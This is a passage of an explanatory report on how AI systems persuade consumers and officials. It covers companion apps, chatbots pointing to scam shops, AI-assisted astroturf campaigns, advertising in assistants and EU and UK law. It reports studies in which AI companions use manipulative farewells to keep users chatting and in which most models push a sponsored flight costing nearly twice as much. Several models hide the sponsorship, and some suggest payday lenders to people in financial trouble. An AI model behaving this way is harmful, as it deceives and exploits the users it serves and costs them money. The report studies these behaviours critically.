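All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The hint worked by making people curious, while the others tended to provoke irritated or polite replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving. Guilt had no measurable influence, although several of the messages seemed designed to cause it. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes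 of conversation as after fifteen.

The experiments measured time, messages and words, not spending, and the researchers' companion had nothing to sell. The largest effect was less than a minute and a half of extra time. This might add up across millions of users for a company that shows advertisements, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would pay more or keep a subscription longer.

Some tactics might reduce a company's income. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the same replies to another 1,137 people, those who read the needy or coercive ones were much more inclined to stop using such an app. The hint did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. It was the most effective tactic and one of the least likely to drive customers away, so companies probably have the most reason to keep it.

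*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that every companion app it examined sold its own virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Users could spend it on gifts for their companion or on better AI-generated content, and one app, Linky, also let them gamble it on random draws for collectable cards. Some apps obscured their prices, and users complained in reviews that they couldn't find out the cost or cancel.

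*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes AI companions that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, and warns that companies could use this to make money. The risk is hypothetical but plausible, since someone who feels guilty about leaving might also feel guilty about cancelling a subscription.

### Chatbots that recommend scam shops

A chatbot can also send people to fraudsters by mistake. In a test published in November 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. Perplexity showed a risky website in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The risky sites impersonated real shops, used the names of shops that had closed, or sold counterfeits.

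Of the chatbot answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and only 9% warned against it. Chatbots were more likely to show a risky site when asked about smaller brands or a brand's regional websites, probably because they had less reliable information to go on.

The harm here came from error rather than persuasion, since no one had told the chatbots to promote these sites and they gained nothing by it. Shoppers could still end up worse off than in the eBook experiment, where steering led at most to a less suitable book. A fake shop can take their money, send nothing and keep their card details.

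The percentages apply to Podqi's questions, not to everyday shopping. Someone who asks for a good kettle may never see a link to an obscure regional site. The test involved no shoppers, so it didn't measure how many people would have clicked, paid or lost money. A search engine may also lead people to the same sites. Landymore notes that search results can be manipulated too, but that chatbots present their answers as definitive and people tend to trust them.

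Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advises people to check where a recommendation comes from before they enter any card details. That works when a person makes the payment, but a buyer agent could pick the fake shop and pay it before the agent's owner has seen the address.

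## Can AI lobby lawmakers and regulators better than people can?

The evidence so far doesn't show that AI lobbies officials better than people do. In a large field experiment in 2020, American state legislators replied slightly less often to emails written by an early LLM than to emails written by students. AI has had more success in changing voters' minds. It can also make a paid campaign look like public demand, but people were already doing that on an enormous scale before ChatGPT.

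Lobbying can affect household budgets because officials decide what companies may sell and which costs they can pass on to customers. An organisation could use AI to persuade officials directly, or to persuade voters who then pressure officials. It could also use AI for astroturfing, making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion.

### Emails to 7,200 state legislators

*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, describes an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, on whether legislators could tell an AI's emails from a constituent's. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing email on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these 12 emails to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to write its own. They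 sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and AI writers.

*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) found that legislators replied to 15.4% of emails written by AI and 17.3% of those written by students. The difference was small but statistically significant. At those rates, a campaign would need about 1,120 AI emails to get as many replies as 1,000 human ones, and the extra 120 would cost almost nothing to write. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. They were slightly higher for the AI on education, though possibly by chance. The AI did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by no more than about 4 percentage points.

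Kreps and Kriner used replies as a measure of credibility, reasoning that a busy office would ignore an obviously robotic message. But an office can send a polite reply without the legislator changing a vote, or even seeing the email. Undergraduates wrote the human emails, so the experiment also can't show how GPT-3 would have compared with a professional lobbyist.

Some of the AI's emails contained obvious mistakes, including one that introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. Legislators also told the researchers that they looked for local details, and some represented districts so small that they could spot a fake from the name alone. A 2026 model would rarely make such mistakes and could easily mention a local school or road, so the experiment probably understates how convincing AI emails are now. Better writing may not raise the reply rate much, though, since legislators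 left more than four in five of the human emails unanswered too.

Neither this experiment nor the newer contests between AI and professional canvassers tested whether an AI could change an official's position. Officials have staff to advise them, parties to answer to and past votes to defend, so they may be harder to persuade than the members of the public in those contests. A later project described by the Social Science Research Council was to survey the public instead, on whether people feel differently about writing to politicians once they know that AI may be writing too.

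### Persuading the voters instead

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to what each person had said about their politics.

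*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. That is more than a typical political advertisement does, but it doesn't mean that 2% or 3% of people changed their vote. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, and larger when the chatbot discussed policies instead of personality. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

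The effects were larger in other campaigns. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than 10 points. According to Particle News' *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*, chatbots shifted opposition voters by around 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. One plausible reason is that most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris. If so, AI might be especially effective on the obscure subjects that companies often lobby about, such as emission standards for water heaters, because few people have settled opinions on them.

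The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims, as the most persuasive models in the larger British experiments did. Fact-checking of thousands of these claims found that most were accurate. But in every country and with every model, claims supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those supporting left-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful.

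Participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In an ordinary campaign, voters can close the chat and will hear from the other side.

A persuaded voter also has to act before an official will notice. AI can help with that step, since it got more people to sign real petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and in Google DeepMind's policy studies. The signatures came from real people who chose to sign. None of the experiments tracked whether the signatures reached officials, so their effect on policy is unknown.

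### Eighteen million fake comments

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for priority. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of the comments were fake, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports.

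About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal by Broadband for America, an industry group. The group spent $4.2 million on the campaign, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021), and many of the people whose names appeared had never agreed to sign anything. The campaign used lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details, which they did here by offering prizes. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Her investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress.

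The other side had fakes too. One college student in California, who supported net neutrality, submitted about 7.7 million comments using an automated script.

The fake comments probably weren't why the FCC repealed the rules. There were nearly as many fakes on one side as on the other, and the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal.

LLMs would make a campaign like this harder to detect because they could word each comment differently. Kreps and Kriner point out that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, or about 8 million comments. But the industry campaign cost about 50 cents per comment, and much of that money was supposed to buy real people's names and consent. Even if an LLM invented the names, it couldn't supply real people to confirm their consent when an agency calls to check.

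Until September 2026, people could even inflate the number of comments without writing any. Regulations.gov, the US government's website for commenting on proposed rules, asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented and added their answer, up to 999,999, to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules as a sign of public interest, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on September 4.

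### Gas heaters in Southern California

The best-known recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, and probably passed the cost on to buyers. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

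Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Government Technology also ran the story, under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but reporters had not established that AI generated the comments or that the comments swayed the decision.

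The story says it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign at all, but confirmed that clients can use it to personalise messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial. Either side could be right, but several later accounts state as fact that the campaign used AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026), for example, refers to at least 20,000 AI-generated comments.

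The evidence of forged identities is stronger but still thin. Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and only five replied. Two said they had sent their email, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who had not written could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who had not written had more reason to reply.

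One of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several appeared to come from different people but used the same CiviClick address. An advocacy platform might innocently use one address to send messages for its users, but a shared address makes the senders harder to verify.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that air regulators had received through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving seemingly fake messages against renewable energy. People can forge letters without AI, so these cases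 are better evidence of identity fraud than of what AI can do.

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the Southern California vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, and a consultant has an interest in taking credit. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, so even a modest influence could have been decisive. But the board was also under pressure from local governments, businesses and a federal prosecutor, who had warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

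In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a second one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case. Investigators could get records of who agreed to send a message and what they saw before agreeing, which the agency's survey couldn't replace. Clevinger says the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of about 4% would have been enough to produce 20,000 genuine messages.

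### What lobbyists do that letters can't

The campaign against the air rules also used more traditional lobbying. Southern California Gas and its allies encouraged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Two days before the vote, state legislators from the region argued in a letter to the board's chair, *Oppose South Coast Air Quality Management District Proposed Amended Rules* (2025), that the rules would be costly for residents.

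A board member can ignore an email from a stranger more easily than a letter from a legislator whose help she may need next year. A lobbyist arranges such a letter through relationships that took years to build. An AI can draft the letter and suggest whom to ask, but it can't call in a favour. An official can also rely on a lobbyist's figures partly because the lobbyist would lose access if the figures turned out to be false, whereas a fake constituent has no reputation to lose.

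Mass-produced AI letters may make human lobbyists more valuable. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to pay less attention to the volume of mail and more to polls and town meetings. A genuine letter from a worried resident would then count for less. Officials might also rely more on people they already know, which would favour companies that can afford lobbyists.

AI can't replace campaign money either, although it might help to raise it, as it did for Save the Children. Political donors may respond differently from charity donors, and raising money is very different from having a large donor's relationship with a politician.

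AI is more likely to help with knowledge of procedure. In Britain, a couple built Objector, a service that uses AI to find grounds for objecting to planning applications, after spending hundreds of hours opposing one near their home. It ranks the objections, then writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. This gives residents some of the help they would otherwise have to buy from a consultant, but experts have warned that the resulting objections could overwhelm the planning system.

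This kind of help could matter more in US rulemaking than thousands of similar emails. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that federal law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and puts more weight on the substance of each distinct argument. Both previously had to read and answer comments in federal jobs. A single AI-assisted comment pointing out a real error in an agency's cost estimate might therefore have more effect than 20,000 emails saying the rule is too expensive. A company could use AI for this too, and would have more staff to check the results.

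### Registration, identity checks and disclosure

Lobbying registration laws make only some paid influence visible. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires people who lobby Congress or senior federal officials for pay to register and report their clients, once their work exceeds certain thresholds. It doesn't require organisations to report what they spend on getting the public to write to officials. It also defines a lobbyist as an individual, so it is unclear how it would apply if an AI agent contacted officials by itself on a company's behalf.

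The California case shows how much these records can leave out. State filings list the parent company of Southern California Gas as a client of California Strategies, a lobbying firm where Klink is a partner. But Klink also runs his own firm, and he did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the emails. The filings give reason to ask whether the gas company paid, but they don't show that it did.

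Identity checks on public comments are also often weak. Regulations.gov lets people comment anonymously, which protects an employee who wants to criticise her own industry but makes fakes harder to trace. The Southern California agency has considered a secure portal for comments and more aggressive checks on the emails it already has. A portal that confirmed each address would stop the crudest forgeries but would also discourage some real people from writing.

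California has gone further with SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law says an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, meetings and rulemaking, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. They don't have to disclose that they used it.

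The ban applies only to impersonation that uses AI. If CiviClick did not use AI, as it says, the ban would not have covered the Southern California emails even if someone had forged every name on them, though other laws against fraud or identity theft might have. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) records that two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would hinder public participation without doing much about fraud.

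An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it doesn't cover an email to a regulator. A 2025 bill on bot disclosure, which the Emerging Technology Observatory lists as *California AB 410*, proposed to amend that law, but in June 2026 the committee still described the old wording as current.

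SB 1159 also lets agencies check submissions with the detection tools that large AI companies must provide under another California law. The committee describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they may not help much with written comments. Kreps and Kriner cite research in which software identified AI-written text with close to 90% accuracy. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 letters, of which an AI wrote 1,000, and its software classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The software would flag 900 of the AI's letters and 900 of the 9,000 that people wrote. Even a correct flag wouldn't prove fraud, because a real resident may have asked ChatGPT to help with the letter.

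## What do AI companies allow their assistants to do?

ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries carry advertising, while Anthropic has ruled it out for Claude. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But other businesses build shopping and travel assistants on these companies' models, and can instruct them to favour a sponsor. When researchers gave 23 models a mild instruction of this kind, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

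### Which assistants carry advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or roughly a dollar for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. That rate is about ten times the one *Just Ask for a Table* gives for the first six weeks. Ad revenue doesn't measure how much more users spend because of the ads.

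*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the companies' official positions as of May 2026. The table combines these positions with OpenAI's more recent description of ChatGPT.

| Assistant | Advertising | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers and during image generation, on the Free and Go plans | Advertisers can't shape, rank or alter answers |
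| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers | A short message explains how the advertisement relates to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some markets inside the AI-written summary | Advertisements come from Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Conversations may affect the advertisements people see on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but no sponsored ones | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
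| Claude | None | Advertisers don't influence answers |

Google's Gemini app may be the next assistant to carry ads. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported on December 7 that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop advertising for the app.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have also introduced ways to buy products through their assistants. The official descriptions that Qiu and Mei collected don't include the commission, if any, that the companies take. A commission could create a stronger conflict of interest than a fixed payment per click. At 5%, for example, an assistant's owner would earn £20 from a £400 washing machine and £40 from an £800 one.

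### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), ChatGPT's ad system has a separate LLM that uses several messages to work out what the user wants and runs an auction among advertisers. The auction considers relevance as well as price, and the winner pays only about what it needs to beat the runner-up.

Suppose one shop bids $2 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and another bids $1.50 with a score of 0.8. Multiplying each bid by its score gives 1.0 for the first shop and 1.2 for the second. The second shop wins and pays about $1.25 a click, the price at which it would match the first shop's result (1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0). A less relevant advertiser can still win by bidding enough.

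OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the advertising system can use the current conversation and the user's language and general location, even if the user has turned personalised advertising off. If it is on, the system can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier responses to advertisements. Advertisers see totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the conversations.

An advertiser can benefit from a conversation without seeing it. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. It doesn't mention debt or savings, and it allows some financial companies to advertise if they meet its criteria. So someone who asks what to do with an inheritance might see an advertisement for an investment product, although OpenAI may also treat topics it doesn't name as sensitive.

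Other companies also use what people type to choose advertisements. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google matches advertisements to both the user's query and the AI's answer, and that Microsoft uses signals from the conversation.

### Can payment change the answer?

OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT can't see them unless the user shares one. If so, the ads are much less intrusive than the persuasion in the eBook experiment, where the chatbot itself promoted the sponsored product.

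Qiu and Mei suggest a way to define commercial influence that would also make it possible to test such claims:

influence = chance of a recommendation with the commercial arrangement − chance without it

If an assistant recommends a mattress in 30% of answers when the mattress's maker is a sponsor and in 10% when it isn't, the sponsorship's influence is 20 percentage points. OpenAI lets people on the free plan remove ads in exchange for lower usage limits, so outsiders could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. Similar answers would support OpenAI's claim, but they wouldn't rule out a bias that affects both kinds of account, such as one from the model's training.

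Naming a product is the easiest kind of influence to detect. An assistant could also describe a whole category of products favourably, direct users towards a particular action, or gradually change what they want. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside an assistant's answers, though researchers have proposed several designs.

Anthropic has decided against even separate advertisements. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and that advertising gives a company reasons to prolong conversations and look for chances to sell. In its example of a user who has trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising might also consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, and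 says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to reconsider this decision.

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for wider access to ChatGPT, and says it doesn't optimise for time spent. Anthropic replies that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on the revenue. ChatGPT's advertising has expanded quickly, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format and more ways to measure results. But the new format is still separate from the assistant's work, so it isn't evidence that payment has begun to affect answers.

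### When a sponsor's flight costs twice as much

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when a business tells the model itself to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with simulated customers of a flight-booking service. They told each model that the company earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested but did not require that the model prioritise those airlines. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

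Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight and the model could bring up a sponsored alternative. In a third, the customer was in serious financial trouble and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit".

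| Model | Recommended the more expensive flight | Hid the sponsorship when mentioning a sponsored alternative | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover richer and poorer customers and, for some models, different levels of reasoning. No model did well throughout. Claude almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always left out the sponsorship. Models rarely hid the price, apart from some older or openly available ones. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem, as with the eBooks.

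The payday loan result matters most for household finances. The models had good reason to refuse the instruction, since an expensive loan is unlikely to help someone who already can't pay their bills. Claude's result shows that a model can follow its operator's other instructions and still decline to promote a harmful product.

On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, judging by details such as their occupation. To find out what drove the recommendations, the researchers varied customers' wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this equation for each model:

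log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, α is the model's general inclination to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's earnings. An extra $200 is half the wealth of someone with $400 but only 0.1% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models had a fairly strong general inclination towards the sponsor, and their recommendations depended more consistently on the customer's wealth than on the size of the commission. The instruction alone seems to have been enough to make them recommend the sponsor, and a larger commission didn't reliably make them recommend it more often. Some already recommended it so often that there was little room for an increase.

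Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually reduced sponsored recommendations, but it often increased them in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, in some cases to above 90%. A company therefore has to test such an instruction on the model it uses. Customers can sometimes protect themselves too. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective of four user requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten openly available models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

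These tests show what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, not how often real travel sites make that request. They also don't cover ChatGPT's advertisements, which OpenAI keeps out of the model's instructions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Assistants also use persuasive language without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied this in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, counting any use of a recognised persuasive technique in an ordinary conversation. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. One LLM played the user, and another labelled the techniques in the replies.

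All but three of 7,657 replies from models that were not instructed to persuade contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 69% of the models' replies. In conversations about mental health, 53% of replies contained encouragement.

This finding is less alarming than it sounds. Giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, so a model that explains why the sky is blue could count as persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive, and no real users took part. When the researchers told models to persuade, attempts to get the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to under 4%, while selective framing became much more common. This second finding is more useful, and an auditor could look for the same change in a shop's chatbot.

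### Company rules on manipulation

If nearly every answer contains some persuasion, a company can't sensibly forbid it all. Anthropic's published rules focus on manipulation instead. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also lets businesses restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against the users it is talking to. Concealing a sponsorship from a traveller is hard to reconcile with these rules, which suggests that a model won't necessarily follow a published principle.

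OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Concealing a commission seems to conflict with honesty and transparency. But the new version relies more on the model's judgement, which varied widely between models in the flight test.

Usage policies apply to customers rather than to the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers individuals, developers, businesses that access Claude through a cloud provider, and people who use products built on Claude. A travel site that runs on Claude must therefore follow Anthropic's rules.

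### Manipulation in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The company is concerned that somebody could misuse a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

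Akbulut and colleagues expanded on tests that Google published under this framework for Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that developers should measure attempts at manipulation as well as its results, because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release. But attempts didn't predict success in their experiments, so a company that only counts manipulative phrases could misjudge the risk.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, which concern harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to deal with the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

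OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, but a threshold that high excludes most of the ways people could lose savings. If a chatbot cost a million savers £2,000 each, the total of £2 billion would fall far short of it, as does the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2025. Google's framework at least requires the company to measure manipulation, but it too concerns severe harm, and a bank's chatbot that recommends a slightly worse fund would probably not qualify. Ordinary commercial steering is therefore left mostly to usage policies and advertising rules.

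### Sellers who don't need permission

Companies can enforce those rules by closing accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many of the banned users were manipulating people. Some of them may also have opened new accounts.

A seller who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers has no account for the developer to close. The developer can't see the conversations, and the seller can rewrite the instructions or train the model further. Capable models are available to download, including the one in the British political experiments that was small enough to run on a laptop.

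The large companies' rules still matter because they cover so many people. OpenAI's decision to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's answers affects more than a billion people, while a small shop with a downloaded model can persuade only visitors to its site. The rules are least effective against fraudsters, who have little reason to choose a service that could close their account.

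## What do EU and UK law forbid?

EU and UK consumer law forbid a shop's chatbot from exploiting a customer's distress to make a sale, even if nothing it says is false. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative AI, but an authority has to show that the manipulation caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. No EU or UK authority is known to have penalised a company for how its chatbot persuaded consumers, so much of what follows is interpretation.

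Suppose a woman tells a mattress shop's chatbot that she has lost her job, is sleeping badly and has an interview next week. The shop has instructed the chatbot to use customers' worries to sell its most expensive models. The chatbot replies that tired people interview badly, and recommends a €2,400 mattress with a three-year loan, although a €600 one would suit her just as well. At 15% interest, she would repay about €3,000.

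The table shows how the main laws would apply. The last two rows assume that she lives in the UK.

| Law | Does it cover this sale? | Who enforces it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly | National market surveillance authorities | Distorted behaviour, and significant harm that happened or was reasonably likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Very probably | National consumer authorities and courts | An unfair practice likely to change a buying decision |
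| Digital Services Act | Only if the sale takes place on a platform such as a marketplace | National regulators, and the European Commission for the largest platforms | A manipulative interface or a banned kind of advertising |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, for the use of her data | Data protection authorities | Use of her data without a valid legal basis, or another breach of the data rules |
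| EU suitability rules | No, because a mattress isn't an investment | National financial regulators | Investment advice that doesn't suit the client |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Very probably | Mainly the CMA | Much the same as under the EU directive |
| Consumer Duty | The loan, but not the mattress | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | A failure to act to deliver good outcomes for customers |

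### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Two of the bans concern manipulation, and both have applied since February 2025. A large company that violates either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique or vulnerability | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
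| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person, actual or reasonably likely |

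Subliminal techniques are the least likely to matter in a text chat. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes them as sounds, images or touch too brief or subtle for people to notice, but the customer can read everything the mattress chatbot writes. An authority would have a better chance of showing that the technique was purposefully manipulative, because the shop instructed the chatbot to use people's worries.

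The distortion may be harder to prove. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ban covers systems with either "the objective" or "the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an authority could use the chatbot's instructions to prove the objective without showing that they worked. To prove the effect, it would need evidence that customers would otherwise have chosen differently. One customer's transcript isn't enough for that, but if a shop has tested several versions of its chatbot on randomly chosen customers, its sales records may already contain the evidence.

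Article 5(1)(b) probably fits the mattress sale better, since it requires neither a manipulative technique nor proof that the customer's judgement was impaired. EPR, a European network of disability service providers, emphasises that Article 5(1)(b) protects people with disabilities. The provision also covers people in a "specific social or economic situation". In its guidelines on Article 5, the Commission interprets this to include some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness, because anybody may experience it. A chatbot that exploited loneliness could therefore breach only Article 5(1)(a), unless the user's age, disability or poverty also played a part.

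The guidelines describe a case similar to the mattress loan, in which an algorithm targets people who live in poor neighbourhoods and are in desperate financial trouble with ads for predatory financial products. The mattress shop's loan is less extreme, but paying an unnecessary €2,400 might well be significant harm to someone with no wage, though much less so to someone with a good salary. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

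In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It did not propose to delay or weaken these two bans.

### How the guidelines treat advertising

Advertising is not illegal just because it uses AI. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines don't treat AI that personalises advertisements to people's preferences as inherently manipulative, provided the advertiser complies with Article 5, data protection law, consumer law and the Digital Services Act. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the AI Act's separate ban on social scoring can also allow targeted commercial advertising under certain conditions.

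So a shop that suggests a firmer mattress to a customer who prefers one is safe. A shop that breaks consumer law can't rely on this reassurance, but an authority would still have to show significant harm to prove that the shop violated the AI Act.

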